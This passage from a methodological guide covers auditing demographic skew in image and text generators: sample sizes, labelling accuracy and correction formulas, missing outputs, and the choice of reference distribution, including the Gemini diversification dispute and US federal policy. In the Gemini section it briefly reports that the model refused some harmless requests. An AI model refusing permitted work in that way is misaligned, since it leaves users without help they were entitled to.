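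The correction for multiple tests has to include every test the auditor ran. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies it to all the comparisons so that a user can't correct only the interesting ones. Gupta and Brown corrected the ten tests they reported, but not their 80 separate results for each model and occupation. They flagged 16 of the 80 as too close to 50% to tell which side they fall on. Most of the rest are so far from 50% that a correction would hardly matter.

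Picking the most extreme result also exaggerates it. If the true share of men is 50% for each of 20 occupations and the auditor generates 100 pictures of each, the highest measured share will typically be about 59%. Measuring that occupation again using only new pictures would remove the exaggeration.

### Enough outputs to detect a gap

Power is the chance that a test will detect a gap that really exists, and 80% is a common target. To compare two systems with true shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% level, the number of independent outputs needed from each is about

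7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| True shares of men | Outputs needed from each system |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |

With 20 pictures per system, an auditor would detect even the 20-point gap only about a quarter of the time, so finding no significant difference in a sample that small is almost no evidence about whether the systems differ. If the outputs come in groups, the auditor should multiply the required sample sizes by the design effect.

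When both systems get the same list of occupations, Miller recommends calculating the difference between them for each occupation and averaging the differences. Two systems usually agree to some extent on which occupations are mostly male, and taking differences removes this shared variation. If the systems' male shares vary equally across occupations and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the results by occupation halves the part of the variance that comes from the choice of occupations.

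### Deciding when to stop

An auditor who keeps generating until the result becomes significant will find skew too often. Suppose they test a balanced generator after every 100 pictures, up to 500, and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. They will report a skew about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

The simplest solution is to fix the number of outputs before starting. If images are expensive to generate, the auditor can plan five checks in advance and require a p-value below about 0.016 at each, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 5%. Stopping once the margin of error is narrow enough, say ±5 points, distorts the results much less than stopping once they are significant, because it doesn't favour one answer over another.

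The plan should also specify which subgroups the auditor will compare and how to replace refusals and unusable outputs. The auditor should label results from any comparison added later as exploratory. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of ways to improve image generators, did this in a check by human raters. Its plan allowed three ways of splitting the prompts, and it labelled the result of a fourth split, by prompt type, exploratory.

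## Labelling the people in the outputs

Before an auditor can say that 97% of the engineers in a generator's images are men, a person or a program has to label each image. Large audits nearly always use a program, whose mistakes can distort the measured shares. A classifier that is right 96% of the time for both men and women will label 6.8% of the engineers as women when the true share is 3%, making the generator look less skewed than it is.

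### What a label describes

A generated person has no identity to report, so a label can only record how viewers perceive that person. The "true" share means the share that careful human viewers would report, and where viewers disagree, there may be no single true share.

Girrbach and colleagues defend labelling generated pictures as male or female on the grounds that the pictures contain no real person to misidentify. They accept that gender is a spectrum, that a photograph may not reveal it, and that real people should identify themselves. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) give a similar defence for labelling 56,000 generated faces.

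Using only two gender categories can't show whether a model leaves non-binary people out. When Girrbach and colleagues added "nonbinary" as an option, their labelling model applied it to 332 of 5,675,715 detected people. Either the generators almost never depict non-binary people or the labelling model almost never uses the label. Labelling images can't settle which is true, because non-binary people don't share a particular appearance. Text is easier to label because it can describe a character as non-binary.

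Racial categories are themselves in dispute. Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that race is a social fact about a person's place in society, not an inherent property, so racial statistics have no stable ground truth. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, criticise the categories used in computer vision as badly defined and so broad that they group people who look very different and erase the differences between ethnic groups. They also argue that a single label per face can't describe a substantial part of human diversity.

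Wei and colleagues showed 19 volunteers 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six races named in the prompts, and asked for first impressions. The volunteers' answers matched the prompt for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of White faces. They often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces, and called Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern. The generators may have caused some of this confusion, since two of them produced "Indian" faces that closely resembled their Latino ones. Wei and colleagues merged the three groups into "Others", which made the labels more reliable but meant they could no longer tell whether a model was leaving out Indians or Latinos.

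### Alternatives to fixed categories

Skin-tone scales, such as the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, rate a visible trait from light to dark. But lighting changes how dark a person's skin looks, and a tone scale can't separate a pale East Asian face from a pale European one, so it works better alongside race labels than in place of them. *EmergencyBias* (2026) scored skin tone and gender in images from seven models and found that skin-tone skew varied less between models than gender skew did.

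Researchers can also avoid labelling people altogether. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) generated portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, then clustered the portraits by the similarity of their embeddings. They then checked which clusters matched portraits from occupation prompts. If nearly all the CEOs fall into a cluster made up mostly of pictures prompted as White men, the skew is visible without anyone labelling the CEOs. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) applies clustering to countries. Pictures from prompts that named no country had a similar distribution across the clusters to pictures from prompts that named the United States, and no other pairing was closer.

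A cluster can also form around clothing or backgrounds, so someone still has to interpret it. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object more fundamentally to replacing racial categories with race-like groups that an algorithm finds. Race has real power in society even though people constructed it, and readers will interpret the new groups as races anyway.

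Most audits therefore keep named categories, and they can capture uncertainty in the labels by adding an "unclear" option and using several annotators. For *EquiSteer* (2026), two people labelled 600 generated images and could mark any of them uncertain. On race, they disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the best automatic labeller. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports a similar result for real images from the web. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.654 between human annotators and 0.638 between humans and the classifier. On gender, the classifier often chose male or female where people chose "unclear" or "mixed".

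An auditor with several annotators should keep each annotator's answer, because a majority vote would hide disagreement. If three of five annotators label the person in a picture as a woman, the auditor can add 0.6 to the count of women or put the picture in a separate group of contested pictures.

### Labelling pictures

Software usually detects each face or body, crops the picture around it and passes the crop to a labeller. FairFace and DeepFace are face classifiers that estimate gender, race and age. CLIP is a more general model that converts pictures and captions into comparable embeddings, so the software can check whether a face is closer to "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a woman". This method always picks one of the supplied captions, even when the face is blurred.

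A vision-language model answers a written question about the picture. Girrbach and colleagues had one choose between female, male and unclear for each detected person, and they shuffled the options in case the model favoured a particular letter. They used crops so that the model couldn't guess "man" from a workshop in the background. But how tightly the picture is cropped can also affect the answer. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on 1,988 face photos, once cropped tightly and once with some background. With tight crops, different families of diffusion models leaned in opposite directions on gender. Ordinary vision-language models changed by less than 4% between crops. All of the models did poorly on Latino and Southeast Asian faces.

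Several recent studies have checked their labellers. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, used 1,832 faces generated from prompts such as "a group of three Black women". *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) used a curated set of faces. Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on real photographs from the Chicago Face Database, and Girrbach and colleagues tested their vision-language model on 229 human-labelled images from VisoGender. In Gupta and Brown's study, one author checked 50 of the generated pictures.

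| Labeller | Test pictures | Correct on gender | Correct on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 1,832 generated faces | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| CLIP | 1,832 generated faces | 99.9% | 95.3% |
| DeepFace | 1,832 generated faces | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| FairFace | Curated set | 100% | 92.8% |
| DeepFace | Curated set | 95.7% | 88.4% |
| FairFace | Chicago Face Database | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL2-8B (vision-language model) | 229 VisoGender images | 99.6% | not tested |
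| DeepFace | 50 generated pictures | 96% | not tested |

None of these tests covers exactly what an audit needs. A prompt that asks for Black women tends to produce faces that are easy to label, so the tests in the first three rows don't measure how the labellers handle the ambiguous faces that neutral prompts sometimes produce. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also left out Latino and Middle Eastern faces because earlier work had found them hard to classify. VisoGender and the Chicago Face Database contain no pictures from the audited generators.

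Gupta and Brown checked the labels on 50 of their own pictures and found 48 correct, which is compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 87% to 99%. About a quarter of their pictures showed women, so the check probably included only a dozen or so women. They admit that the check is weak, but argue that no plausible error could turn a balanced set into one with 76.4% men. That is a good defence of the overall figure, but not of the 4-point difference they report between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, which could partly come from DeepFace making different mistakes on the two models' pictures.

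A classifier with high average accuracy can also be less accurate for some groups. When Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on generated faces with emotional expressions, it labelled only 70% of happy White faces and 80% of disgusted ones as White. At the 70% rate, an image model that drew only White people would appear to draw 30% of its people as members of other groups.

### Labelling text

An auditor can avoid having to label the people in a text model's outputs by asking the model to fill in a form with fields for name, gender and ethnicity. But a gender field forces the model to give a gender that it might leave out of a free-form story, so the demographic shares measured from forms may not apply to stories.

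The simplest way to label a protagonist's gender in free text is to count pronouns, but this fails when a story about a woman mostly discusses her father. When there are no pronouns, a program can look up how often people with the protagonist's name are women, but "Taylor" is ambiguous, and "Andrea" is usually a woman's name in English and a man's in Italian. Names are even weaker evidence of race. The most flexible option is to have a second language model, called a judge, read the story and label the protagonist.

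Che and colleagues compared the accuracy of their judge with that of pronoun counts on 300 stories labelled by hand. Two of the authors labelled the stories without seeing the automatic labels and agreed on the protagonist's gender in 94% of them, and a third author settled the rest. On 200 stories drawn from across the experiment, the judge was right 98.5% of the time and the pronoun counts 91.0%. On the other 100, where the two methods disagreed, the judge was right 72% of the time and the counts 23%.

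On the disputed stories, the judge answered "unclear" in 22 of its 28 errors and gave the opposite gender in only one. On the other 200 stories it made three errors, each time labelling a non-binary protagonist "unclear". A judge can therefore be 98.5% accurate overall and still do poorly on the smallest group. The stories were only about 80 words long, so the check doesn't measure how well the judge would follow a long story with several characters.

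### Correcting for labelling errors

An auditor who knows a labeller's error rates can correct the overall share without knowing which labels are wrong. Sensitivity is the share of women whom the labeller calls women, and specificity is the share of men whom it calls men. The observed share of women combines the women it recognises with the men it mislabels:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

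Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a generator draws 30 women and 970 men, and the labeller is 96% accurate on both. It labels about 29 of the women and 39 of the men as women, so it reports 68 women, or 6.8%, though more than half of those 68 are men. The formula gives (0.068 + 0.96 − 1) / 0.92, or about 3%, which matches the true share.

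| True share of women | Share reported by a 96% accurate labeller |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 31.6% |
| 10% | 13.2% |
| 3% | 6.8% |
| 0% | 4% |

The errors cancel when the set is balanced and distort the results most when it is heavily skewed, which is the case auditors care about most. When nearly everyone is a man, the labeller mistakes many more men for women than women for men. It more than doubles a true share of 3% women, and it reports some women even when the generator never produces any.

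The correction requires the accuracy for each gender, not just the overall accuracy. DeepFace's 95.7% accuracy on the curated set in *Embedding Arithmetic* combines about 99% on one gender with about 93% on the other. A true share of 3% women will be measured as 10% if DeepFace is more accurate on women, and as 4% if it is more accurate on men.

Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, developed a version for image generators called CLEAM. They paid people to label about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2, an older face generator, and 64.2% of the faces were labelled as women. A classifier that recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men gave an estimate of 61.0%, which CLEAM corrected to 63.8%. A less accurate classifier gave 53.2%, which CLEAM corrected to 63.6%. For one Stable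 Diffusion prompt, 18.6% of the images showed women. The estimate using CLIP was 20.3%, and the corrected figure was 18.7%. Teo and colleagues note that the improvements reported for some debiasing methods were smaller than the measurement errors they found.

With more than two categories, the auditor needs to know how often the labeller mistakes each group for every other group, and then solves one equation per group. If the labeller can hardly tell two of the groups apart, as with Latino and Middle Eastern faces, small changes in the error rates will cause large changes in the corrected shares.

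### Uncertainty in the error rates

CLEAM's interval treats the error rates as known, but an auditor has to estimate them from a limited number of hand-labelled outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, its standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

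where *p* is the observed share among *n* outputs, *θ* is the corrected share, *r* is the sensitivity, *s* is the specificity, and the hand-labelled set contains *m*₀ men and *m*₁ women.

In the example with 1,000 pictures, treating the 96% rates as exact gives a 95% margin of ±1.7 points around the corrected 3%. If the rates come from 200 hand-labelled men and 200 hand-labelled women, the margin is ±3.3 points, and the interval runs from 0% to about 6%. Nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from the rate measured on the men, because *θ*² is tiny. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the hand-labelling. With 350 men and 50 women, the margin falls to ±2.8 points.

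Hand-labelling 400 randomly chosen pictures from the audit, without using the classifier, would do better still, with a margin of about ±1.7 points. So an auditor may not need a classifier for a very skewed prompt. If the auditor uses one, people can recheck every picture it labelled as a woman (68 in this example) and a random sample of the rest.

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, combines the human labels with the classifier's. Suppose people find 3% women in 400 randomly chosen pictures, while the classifier reports 7.5% for those 400 and 6.8% for all 1,000. The sample seems to contain slightly too many women, so the method lowers the 3% by part of the 0.7-point difference. Lee and colleagues show that this method can be biased if the hand-labelled pictures come from a different source than the rest, whereas the correction formula still works as long as the classifier's error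 rates are the same in both groups.

A classifier's error rates may differ between generators. Suppose two models both draw 3% women, and the classifier recognises 96% of women from either, but 99% of one model's men and 95% of the other's. An auditor who assumes it recognises 97% of men from both will report corrected shares of 0.9% and 5.1%, although the true shares are equal. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which using the same error rates for both models produced a corrected result that ranked the wrong model higher, with high statistical confidence. The task was grading answers to biology questions, and the judges were far less accurate than a good gender classifier. An auditor comparing systems should hand-label some outputs from each to estimate their error rates separately.

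### Outputs without a label

Some outputs go unlabelled because the model refuses the request, the picture has no visible face, or the labeller is unsure. These outputs are rarely a random sample. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) treats filters that suppress certain identities as a separate type of bias.

Girrbach and colleagues removed 302,829 pictures, about 9% of the total, because they showed people but nobody of recognisable gender. A sample of these contained people who were blurred, distant or in shadow, as well as infants and non-human creatures. Wei and colleagues had few failures with neutral prompts, but a face detector found no face in 29.1% of one model's pictures of a "fearful person" and 20.7% of another's, often because the person had covered their face with both hands. They replaced these pictures until they had 1,000 usable ones, which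 maintained the sample size but limited the results to people with visible faces. If 80% of the usable pictures showed men and 29.1% of the full set had no detectable face, the share of men in the full set could be from 57% to 86%.

Forcing a labeller to give an answer can turn real ambiguity into an apparently confident label. In Gupta and Brown's study, DeepFace labelled every picture "Man" or "Woman", with no option to abstain. Luo and colleagues ask their labeller again whenever it answers "unknown", and discard the picture only if it keeps giving that answer.

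A better approach is to report how many outputs fell into each group and calculate the share with the unlabelled ones counted each way. Suppose 1,000 requests for an engineer give these results:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Labelled as a man | 810 |
| Labelled as a woman | 40 |
| Gender unclear | 80 |
| No visible face | 50 |
| Request refused | 20 |

Dropping the last three rows gives 4.7% women. Counting all 150 of those outputs as men gives 4.0%, and counting them all as women gives 19.0%. If women hold 22% of the jobs, the model underrepresents them even on the highest count. If they hold 16%, these results don't show whether it does, and the auditor should have people look at the 130 unlabelled pictures. These bounds don't include sampling error or labelling errors among the other 850 outputs, so the auditor should allow for those separately.

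An audit of what users see should leave refusals out of the calculation and report their number separately, because users never see a person when a request is refused. Leaving them out narrows the range here to between 4.1% and 17.3%. An audit of what the model would have drawn without its filter has to include refusals.

In text, a story can leave the engineer's gender unspecified, as the prompt did, and this is common in some genres, such as children's stories. The auditor should count these characters as a separate category, not as missing data, and use the bounds only for stories that indicate a gender but that the labeller couldn't classify.

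## Choosing the reference distribution

Suppose an image model draws women in 31% of its pictures of chief executives. Women hold 31% of these jobs in the official US figures that Gupta and Brown use, so the model matches the workforce. If the reference is equal shares of men and women, the model underrepresents women by 19 percentage points.

The choice of reference can even reverse the direction of a skew. These are three of Gupta and Brown's results for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium:

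| Occupation | Women in the pictures | Women in the US workforce | Skew from equal shares | Skew from the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 55% | 74% | +5 points | −19 points |
| Social worker | 55% | 82% | +5 points | −27 points |
| Pilot | 2% | 9% | −48 points | −7 points |

The outputs for pilots look very skewed when the reference is equal shares, while those for teachers and social workers look balanced to within sampling error. When the reference is the workforce, the outputs for social workers deviate from it the most of the three.

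The two references conflict on average across Gupta and Brown's 20 occupations. A generator that matched the official workforce figures would be an average of 31 points from equal shares, while Stable Diffusion 1.5, which drew 77% men, averaged 28.9. An auditor who measured only the distance from equal shares would rate a perfect copy of the workforce slightly worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Three models from image search

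This debate began before image generators were common. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared Google's top 100 image results for each of 45 occupations with US labour statistics. The search results slightly exaggerated the gender differences between occupations and showed slightly too few women overall. For an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, about 45% of the people in the results would be women.

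Kay and colleagues described three ways to set the shares. The stereotype model keeps or increases the exaggeration. Users may rate such results highly, but the results could make people's beliefs about occupations less accurate. The reality model matches the shares in the workforce and would have required only small changes to Google's results. The balanced model moves every occupation towards equal shares. Users may find it less accurate at first, but Kay and colleagues suggest that it could weaken stereotypes over time.

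Munson and his colleagues didn't recommend any of the three reference distributions. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), Munson said he hoped designers would at least be "making conscious choices".

All three models are normative targets, meaning views about what the shares should be. An auditor can also use a reference only as a descriptive baseline, to measure how far the outputs are from known figures. Van der Linden and colleagues call workforce figures "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal". They expanded the three models into five patterns an audit might find: outputs can match the workforce, exaggerate its differences, reduce them, show a group too often in every occupation, or show it too rarely in every occupation.

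In an audit by Van der Linden and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 portrayed 85% of software developers as women, compared with 20% in the workforce. Some people will see that 65-point gap as an error and others as a welcome challenge to a stereotype, and the count doesn't show which view is right. The researchers accept that overrepresenting women in high-status jobs could be aspirational, but they consider it harmful that all four models in the audit portrayed housekeepers as almost exclusively Hispanic.

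### Equal shares

Equal shares require no outside data, so an auditor can use them in any country and for prompts such as "a competent person", for which no official statistics exist. Park et al. and Onoda et al. measured balance against equal shares.

Equal shares can be defended as a target because a neutral prompt gives no reason to prefer one group. Anyone who thinks discrimination helped produce today's workforce also has a reason not to copy its proportions into new pictures. Balancing a set of fictional engineers also doesn't take a job from anyone, unlike a hiring quota.

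The main objection is that people also use pictures as information. If half the pilots in a set of images are women, a viewer who knows nothing about the profession could reasonably conclude that half of real pilots are women.

An equal share also depends on how many groups are listed. It is 16.7% with Wei and colleagues' original six racial categories and 25% with the four left after they merged some. A model that draws Black people in 20% of its pictures overrepresents them under six categories and underrepresents them under four. Similarly, adding a non-binary category would set the target for each gender at one third, which few people would defend.

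### Workforce and population statistics

Workforce figures are the usual reference for occupations. Kay and colleagues, Gupta and Brown, and van der Linden and colleagues all used them. The argument for using them as a target is accuracy, since someone illustrating a report on engineering may want the people in it to resemble real engineers. A large set of such pictures would reflect the profession's actual demographic makeup. The figures also come from outside the audit, so the auditor can't adjust them to suit a conclusion.

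The argument against using workforce statistics as the reference is that they reflect past discrimination as well as people's own choices. If employers turned women away from engineering, an image generator that matches the current share of women engineers repeats that imbalance in every new set of pictures. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that depicting existing inequities accurately can make them seem natural.

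Official statistics also leave groups out. The US survey that most of these audits rely on doesn't give occupational figures for non-binary workers or for combinations of race and gender, such as Black women.

Differences in counting rules can look like skew. The US survey asks about Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, so it counts many Hispanic workers as White too, and its shares add up to more than 100%. The models in van der Linden and colleagues' audit gave more than one racial label to fewer than 1% of their fictional workers. Suppose 35 of an occupation's 100 workers are White and not Hispanic, and another 35 are Hispanic and also counted as White. The official White share is 70%. A model that reproduced these workers exactly, but labelled the Hispanic ones only as Hispanic, would appear to have a White share of 35%.

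Official figures that ask about ethnicity separately from race count Hispanic workers under both, which probably affects the published results. Van der Linden and colleagues found that, on average, the share of White workers in model outputs was 31 points below the official figure. The share of Black workers was 9 points below, Hispanic workers 17 points above and Asian workers 12 points above. These gaps would cancel out if both sets of shares added up to 100%, but they add up to −11. The double counting might therefore explain about a third of the White shortfall. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute the overlap to mixed-race workers whom the models leave out, but much of it probably comes from the separate ethnicity question. An auditor can avoid the problem by using official figures that count non-Hispanic White workers separately.

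### Training data

Comparing outputs with the training data shows whether a model adds skew of its own. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) investigates why a model's outputs would be more skewed than its training data, given that the model learns by fitting that data.

They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open model trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four neutral prompts. They then sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation, and used a classifier to label perceived gender in both sets. They defined amplification as

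|generated share of women − 50| − |training share of women − 50|

In one example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of the engineers in the generated images. The distance from equal shares rose from 25 to 40 points, an apparent amplification of 15 points. The average across occupations was 12.6 points, excluding occupations where the model and the training data leaned towards different genders.

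Much of this came from differences between the captions and the prompts. Nearly 60% of the training captions mentioned gender, but none of the prompts did. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. The training captions mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male mechanics.

Suppose a training set has images of 900 male and 100 female mechanics, and the captions don't state a gender for 630 of the men and 32 of the women. Women then make up 10% of all the mechanics but only 4.8% of those with neutral captions. A model that reproduced this pattern exactly would draw women 4.8% of the time when asked for "a mechanic". Compared with the full training set, it would seem to amplify the skew by about 5 percentage points, even though it added no skew of its own.

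Captions differed from prompts in other ways as well. Those containing "president" often referred to the head of a company or club, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions closer to the prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.6 points |
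| Only captions that do not state a gender | 8.7 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.8 points |
| Similar captions that do not state a gender | 4.4 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.7 points |

The last figure understates amplification, because a model can easily draw a woman when the caption asks for one. For captions that didn't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points. In the closest match between captions and ordinary prompts, it still averaged 1.1 points for "A photo of the face of" an occupation and 8.7 for "A portrait photo of" one. The remaining amplification could come from the text encoder, whose own training data is private, or from guidance, which can enlarge a majority by itself.

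Anyone who claims that a model amplifies bias in its training data should compare its outputs with the training images whose captions resemble the prompts. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models because the developers haven't released the data.

Readers also need to check what "amplification" means in each study. Gupta and Brown use it to mean gaps between a model's outputs and the workforce. If women hold 20% of the jobs in an occupation but appear in 10% of the training pictures of that occupation, a model whose outputs show 10% women amplifies the workforce's skew but matches its training data.

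Matching the training data is a weak defence of a model's outputs. Users, much like auditors, type short prompts that leave gender open, and they get 10% women among the engineers whether the model or its training captions caused the skew.

### Comparable human-made media

Generated pictures often replace stock photographs or search results, and generated stories replace human-written ones. Comparing each with what it replaces shows whether the switch makes representation better or worse. Van der Linden and colleagues make this comparison informally, noting that audits of image search found modest exaggeration and too few women, whereas the language models they studied exaggerated strongly and showed some groups far too often.

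Human-made media have skews of their own. For an occupation that is half women, a generator that drew 45% women would match Google's 2013 results but fall 5 points short of both equal shares and the workforce. The result also depends on whether the auditor compares the output with stock photographs, news pictures or advertisements. Recent collections may already contain generated pictures.

### The user's country or the world

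Gupta and Brown warn that US figures may not apply in other cultures. A service with users in many countries could aim to match each user's country, which would make its pictures look familiar. But the service may not know where a user is, or whether the picture is meant for readers elsewhere. Many countries also don't publish occupational figures by race, and racial categories vary between countries.

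World population shares avoid favouring any one country, but they can differ greatly from every local reference. About 60% of the world's people live in Asia, while Asian workers are a small minority of the US workforce. A generator that matched world shares would look heavily skewed when audited against the US workforce, and vice versa.

Van der Linden and colleagues put "in the United States" in every prompt, which made US statistics a natural reference even for models from China and France. Their results may therefore not apply to requests that name no country.

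### Matching prompts to official categories

To use workforce statistics, an auditor has to match each prompt to an official category. Gupta and Brown's "cleaner" shows how much can depend on this. Women are about 29% of US janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. Gupta and Brown combined the two categories into a weighted average of 46%. For a model that drew 35% women, the verdict would vary widely:

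| Official category | Women in the category | Skew of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Janitors and building cleaners | 29% | +6 points |
| Both categories combined | 46% | −11 points |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 89% | −54 points |

The four models tested drew only 8% to 20% women, a smaller share than in any of these references, though the size of the shortfall depended on the category.

The reference for "scientist" was a broad category that is 48% female. It includes physicists (about 20% women), biologists (about 50%) and psychologists (about 75%). The models generated between 1% and 18% women, below even the figure for physicists, although 100 pictures are too few to distinguish 18% from 20%. If a model had generated 30%, whether it underrepresented women would have depended on which kind of scientist its pictures showed.

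Some prompts have no exact match. The official list has no babysitters, so Gupta and Brown used childcare workers, who are 94% women.

Kay and colleagues avoided many of these problems by dropping occupations. They removed combined categories such as "Musicians, singers, and related workers", categories with no obvious search term, and jobs that people usually describe with gendered words. Where a category needed interpretation, all three authors had to agree on the search term. This left 96 occupations, and removing those with unsuitable search results left 45. They compared the 45 with all 535 official occupations and found no significant difference in the distribution of gender or ethnicity.

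The simplest remedy is to write narrower prompts. "Hotel housekeeper" and "office janitor" each fit one category much better than "cleaner" does. An auditor who wants to keep "cleaner" because people type it should report the result against each plausible category.

### The dispute over deliberate diversification

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people. Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (2024) that the company faced complaints about inaccurate depictions of historical figures, and that critics including Elon Musk called it "woke". Some of the pictures showed people of colour as Nazi soldiers.

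Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. He wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

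When a prompt asks for a German soldier in the 1940s, the setting largely determines the race of anyone who could appear, so the right reference is the historical population. Gemini's tuning applied a target meant for open requests to prompts like this one. Google agreed with its critics that this was a mistake. The harder disagreement is about open requests, such as one for a person walking a dog.

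Supporters of diversification can point out that an untuned model also has a default demographic mix. It comes from whatever pictures and captions the developer collected, and settings such as guidance can exaggerate its imbalances. Nobody chose that mix because it was accurate or fair, and a developer who leaves it alone still delivers it to every user. On this view, adjusting the shares means choosing the mix deliberately instead of leaving it to accident.

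Opponents reply that someone who asks for a picture of an engineer hasn't asked the developer to correct society. If the developer changes who appears without saying so, the user can't tell which features reflect the world and which reflect the developer's values. The historical pictures also showed that this kind of tuning can override facts, and the same error may be harder to notice with subjects less familiar than Vikings.

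The US government took up the second argument in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the harms of diversity, equity and inclusion, and cites the example of a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when users seek factual information, and developers must not intentionally build in ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the visibility condition by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

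Because of the word "intentionally," the second principle can be read as restricting deliberate correction but not accidental skew. A model that portrays 97% of engineers as men because of its training data may involve no deliberate judgment, whereas a hidden instruction to vary the people it portrays may well count as one. The requirement of truthfulness could cover both the skew and the correction, but only if a request for a fictional engineer counts as a request for factual information.

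That December, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The office told agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Agencies must request basic documents about each model and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations. They have to apply the guidance to image generators only "where practicable", although the order's leading example concerned pictures.

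Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies raised concerns about a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, including the unbiased AI principles (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon issued its own contract templates, which its offices can adapt to each purchase (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

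Neither the order nor the budget office's memorandum specifies a reference distribution. One vendor could report how far its model's outputs are from equal shares, while another could report how far its model's outputs are from the demographic makeup of the workforce. An agency would have no federal standard for deciding which model was less biased.

### What users want

Both sides of the Gemini dispute made claims about what users want, but direct evidence is scarce. Raghavan's statement about dog walkers was a judgment, not a survey result. Kay and colleagues came closer with an experiment that arranged real search results into sets of eight pictures with different gender balances, including all men, all women, equal numbers, and the proportions in the workforce. US participants chose a picture for an imaginary business presentation and rated how well the set matched the occupation.

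Participants preferred sets that fitted the stereotype, giving higher ratings to sets with more men for male-dominated occupations and to sets with more women for female-dominated ones. For an evenly split occupation, the estimated ratings of all-male and all-female sets did not differ significantly.

These results suggest that users notice when pictures differ from what they expect. They don't show which shares users consider fair, because the question was about how well the pictures matched a search term. Each participant also saw only one set per occupation, so nobody compared balanced and stereotyped sets side by side. A better survey would show people several large sets, explain how each compares with the workforce, and ask which they would want for a particular purpose, such as a textbook or an advertisement.

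### Stating the reference in advance

An auditor should write down the reference distributions before generating any outputs. Otherwise, someone who finds that 35% of the cleaners a model depicts are women can pick whichever official category supports the conclusion they want. For each reference, the auditor should record the source and year of the figures, the country, the official category code and the list of groups. They should also record whether the reference is a baseline or a target, and explain why if it is a target.

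Reporting results against at least two references shows readers how much the verdict depends on the choice of reference. For occupations, equal shares and the national workforce are a sensible minimum, since both are easy to use and people who disagree about fairness often favour one or the other. An auditor who wants to claim that the model amplifies imbalances in its training data must also compare the outputs with that data. Prompts with a historical or local setting need their own reference, and the auditor should keep their results separate from those for open requests.

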